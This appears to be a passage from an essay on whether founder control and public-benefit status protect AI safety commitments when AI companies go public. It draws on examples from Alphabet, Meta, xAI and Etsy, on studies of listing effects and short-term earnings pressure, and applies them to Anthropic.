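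Google DeepMind has no public shareholders of its own. Alphabet owns it and can change its budget or priorities. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had rejected DeepMind's request for more independence. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of Alphabet's votes, but their control has not always made the company careful. Google listed in 2004 with the motto "Don't be evil" and within eight years had settled two federal privacy cases, one for a record $22.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times.

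Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could delay a model for a year if he wanted to, or ignore shareholders who wanted more caution. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted activists who tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue. Founder control kept these outside shareholders from getting the company to give safety more attention.

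Musk has similar power at SpaceX, which owns xAI. He founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. SpaceX now also has a commercial interest in the growth of its rival Anthropic, which may pay it about $3.1 billion a month for computing power.

### Other companies that listed or promised a public benefit

The best-known study of how listing changes a company is Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). Because companies that list differ from those that don't, Bernstein studied only American companies that had applied to list, some of which withdrew. He used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each application to separate the effect of listing from other differences between the companies, since a falling market makes companies withdraw for reasons that have little to do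 with their research.

Companies that went public produced about as many patents as before, but their new patents received about 40% fewer citations than those of companies that stayed private. Many of the best inventors left, and among those who stayed, their work became less original. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology.

Bernstein studied patents rather than safety, but safety researchers could leave for the same reason. Anthropic's early employees can now sell very valuable shares, and some who joined for the mission may leave. Bernstein also found a weaker effect where managers were better protected from shareholders, which suggests the founders' control should help.

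A survey of 401 financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, published in 2005, gives more direct evidence of short-term pressure. About 80% said they would cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like to meet an earnings target. Safety research is also easy to cut, because investors would see the saving at once and might never notice the loss. However, private ownership did not protect Anthropic's pause commitment. The company made it when it was worth about $4 billion, as itbb points out in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and loosened it nine months before listing.

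Research on benefit corporations is not very encouraging. *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021), by Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, found that most of the purposes stated by listed benefit corporations were too vague to enforce, and that shareholders still held the power. Haskell Murray found in 2015 that fewer than one in ten of the early benefit corporations he checked had produced the public report their state required.

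Shareholders can quickly change a company's priorities, as they did at the online marketplace Etsy. When Etsy listed in 2015, it held a certificate from B Lab, a non-profit that assesses companies' social and environmental conduct, though it was not legally a benefit corporation. Two years later, with the share price down and activist investors demanding lower costs, the board replaced the chief executive and cut jobs. Etsy then gave up the certificate because keeping it would have required becoming a benefit corporation. At Anthropic, activist investors could not win a vote on changes like these as long as four of its founders opposed them.
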